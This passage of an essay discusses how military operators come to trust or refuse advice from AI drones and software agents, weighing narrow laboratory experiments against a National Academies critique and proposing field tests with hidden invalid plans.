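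Commanders can also pressure people to rely on a machine. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, says that simulations and exercises will be key to boosting operators' trust in drones that fly alongside crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). An exercise designed to calibrate trust, rather than boost it, succeeds when operators learn to refuse bad advice. In October, the head of US Army Cyber Command told a conference that AI was here to stay and "we should all just embrace it". Someone under that command who refuses an agent's proposal may have to justify the refusal to a superior, which no participant in the building search has had to do.

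The same general said that headquarters staff in his command watch software agents at work and decide which tasks the agents may eventually do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, a person checks all of their work. An operator who later works with an approved agent will rely partly on the judgement of those staff. If the agent fails, the responsibility could fall on the operator, the staff or the developers. *A Rulebook for Surprises*, written by a test pilot for War on the Rocks, argues that manuals should set out what operators answer for, because operators otherwise have no reason to trust autonomous aircraft. In the building search, the person who makes the choice also suffers the harm, whereas a wrong approval in targeting usually endangers people somewhere else.

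Some effects take longer to appear than an experiment lasts. An Air Force cyber adviser quoted in MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser* worries that operators will lose their skills if AI does all the work. They would then be less able to check the AI's work, so reliance that was sensible in the first month could be overtrust by the third year.

### An objection about organisations and goals

In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, criticises this way of studying trust. It says researchers have neglected the organisations around a machine, including how people negotiate and align their goals. It also says they have defined trust too narrowly, studying only what makes people rely on a machine or comply with it under risk. The committee wants them to study how trust develops over many interactions and affects cooperation.

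The building search shows why goals matter. Suppose the machine advises speed because it has information that another unit is pinned down two streets away. The soldier lacks this information and thinks the machine undervalues his safety. The committee warns of this case, in which people distrust a machine because it acts on wider information than they have. If there is a 50% chance of a gunman in the building, a soldier with a cut-off of 0.30 is right to refuse by his own goals, but mistaken by those of a commander whose cut-off is 0.75. Measuring the soldier's trust cannot settle whose goals should define a trust breakdown.

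The committee also notes that calibrated trust does not always improve results. If the soldier and the drone tend to be wrong at the same buildings, it hardly matters which one he believes. A person may also sensibly rely on a machine that performs worse than they would, when this frees their attention for something more important. The reliance threshold reflects that benefit only if the modeller includes it in the costs.

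The best defense of a narrow task is that it makes causes identifiable. An experimenter can trace a refusal to a hidden sensor reading only because the briefing, the bonus and the soldier's orders are the same for everyone. Adding a commander's rebukes, stories from other units and shared blame as three more two-level factors would turn eight versions of the machine into 64 conditions. The committee itself accepts that reliance and compliance "may make sense" as the main measures when a machine has a well-defined role in a particular task.

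Some military uses of AI are narrow by design. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programmes, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that restricted uses let operators judge what the results should look like and so question the machine's output. The laboratory task may be a fair model for a drone that only scans buildings, but it is a poor one for an agent that plans a campaign with several commands.

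The reply defends narrow experiments as a way to find causes, but it cannot show that they include the causes that matter most in the field. The committee recommends field studies, including interviews and observation, to learn what situations people face. Researchers could then add features of those situations to laboratory experiments one at a time. For instance, they could tell half the participants that a commander chose the machine's weights for reasons the participants cannot see, and check whether this reduces refusals.

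A future decision sprint could test how well laboratory results predict crews' decisions. Researchers would first use a laboratory experiment to predict which kinds of invalid plan operators would accept and which display would help them most. During the sprint, the organisers would hide a few invalid plans among the valid ones, record each crew's trust before it chose, and stop any invalid plan from going further. If the crews accepted the kinds of invalid plan that the researchers had predicted, this would be much stronger evidence than a faster average time.
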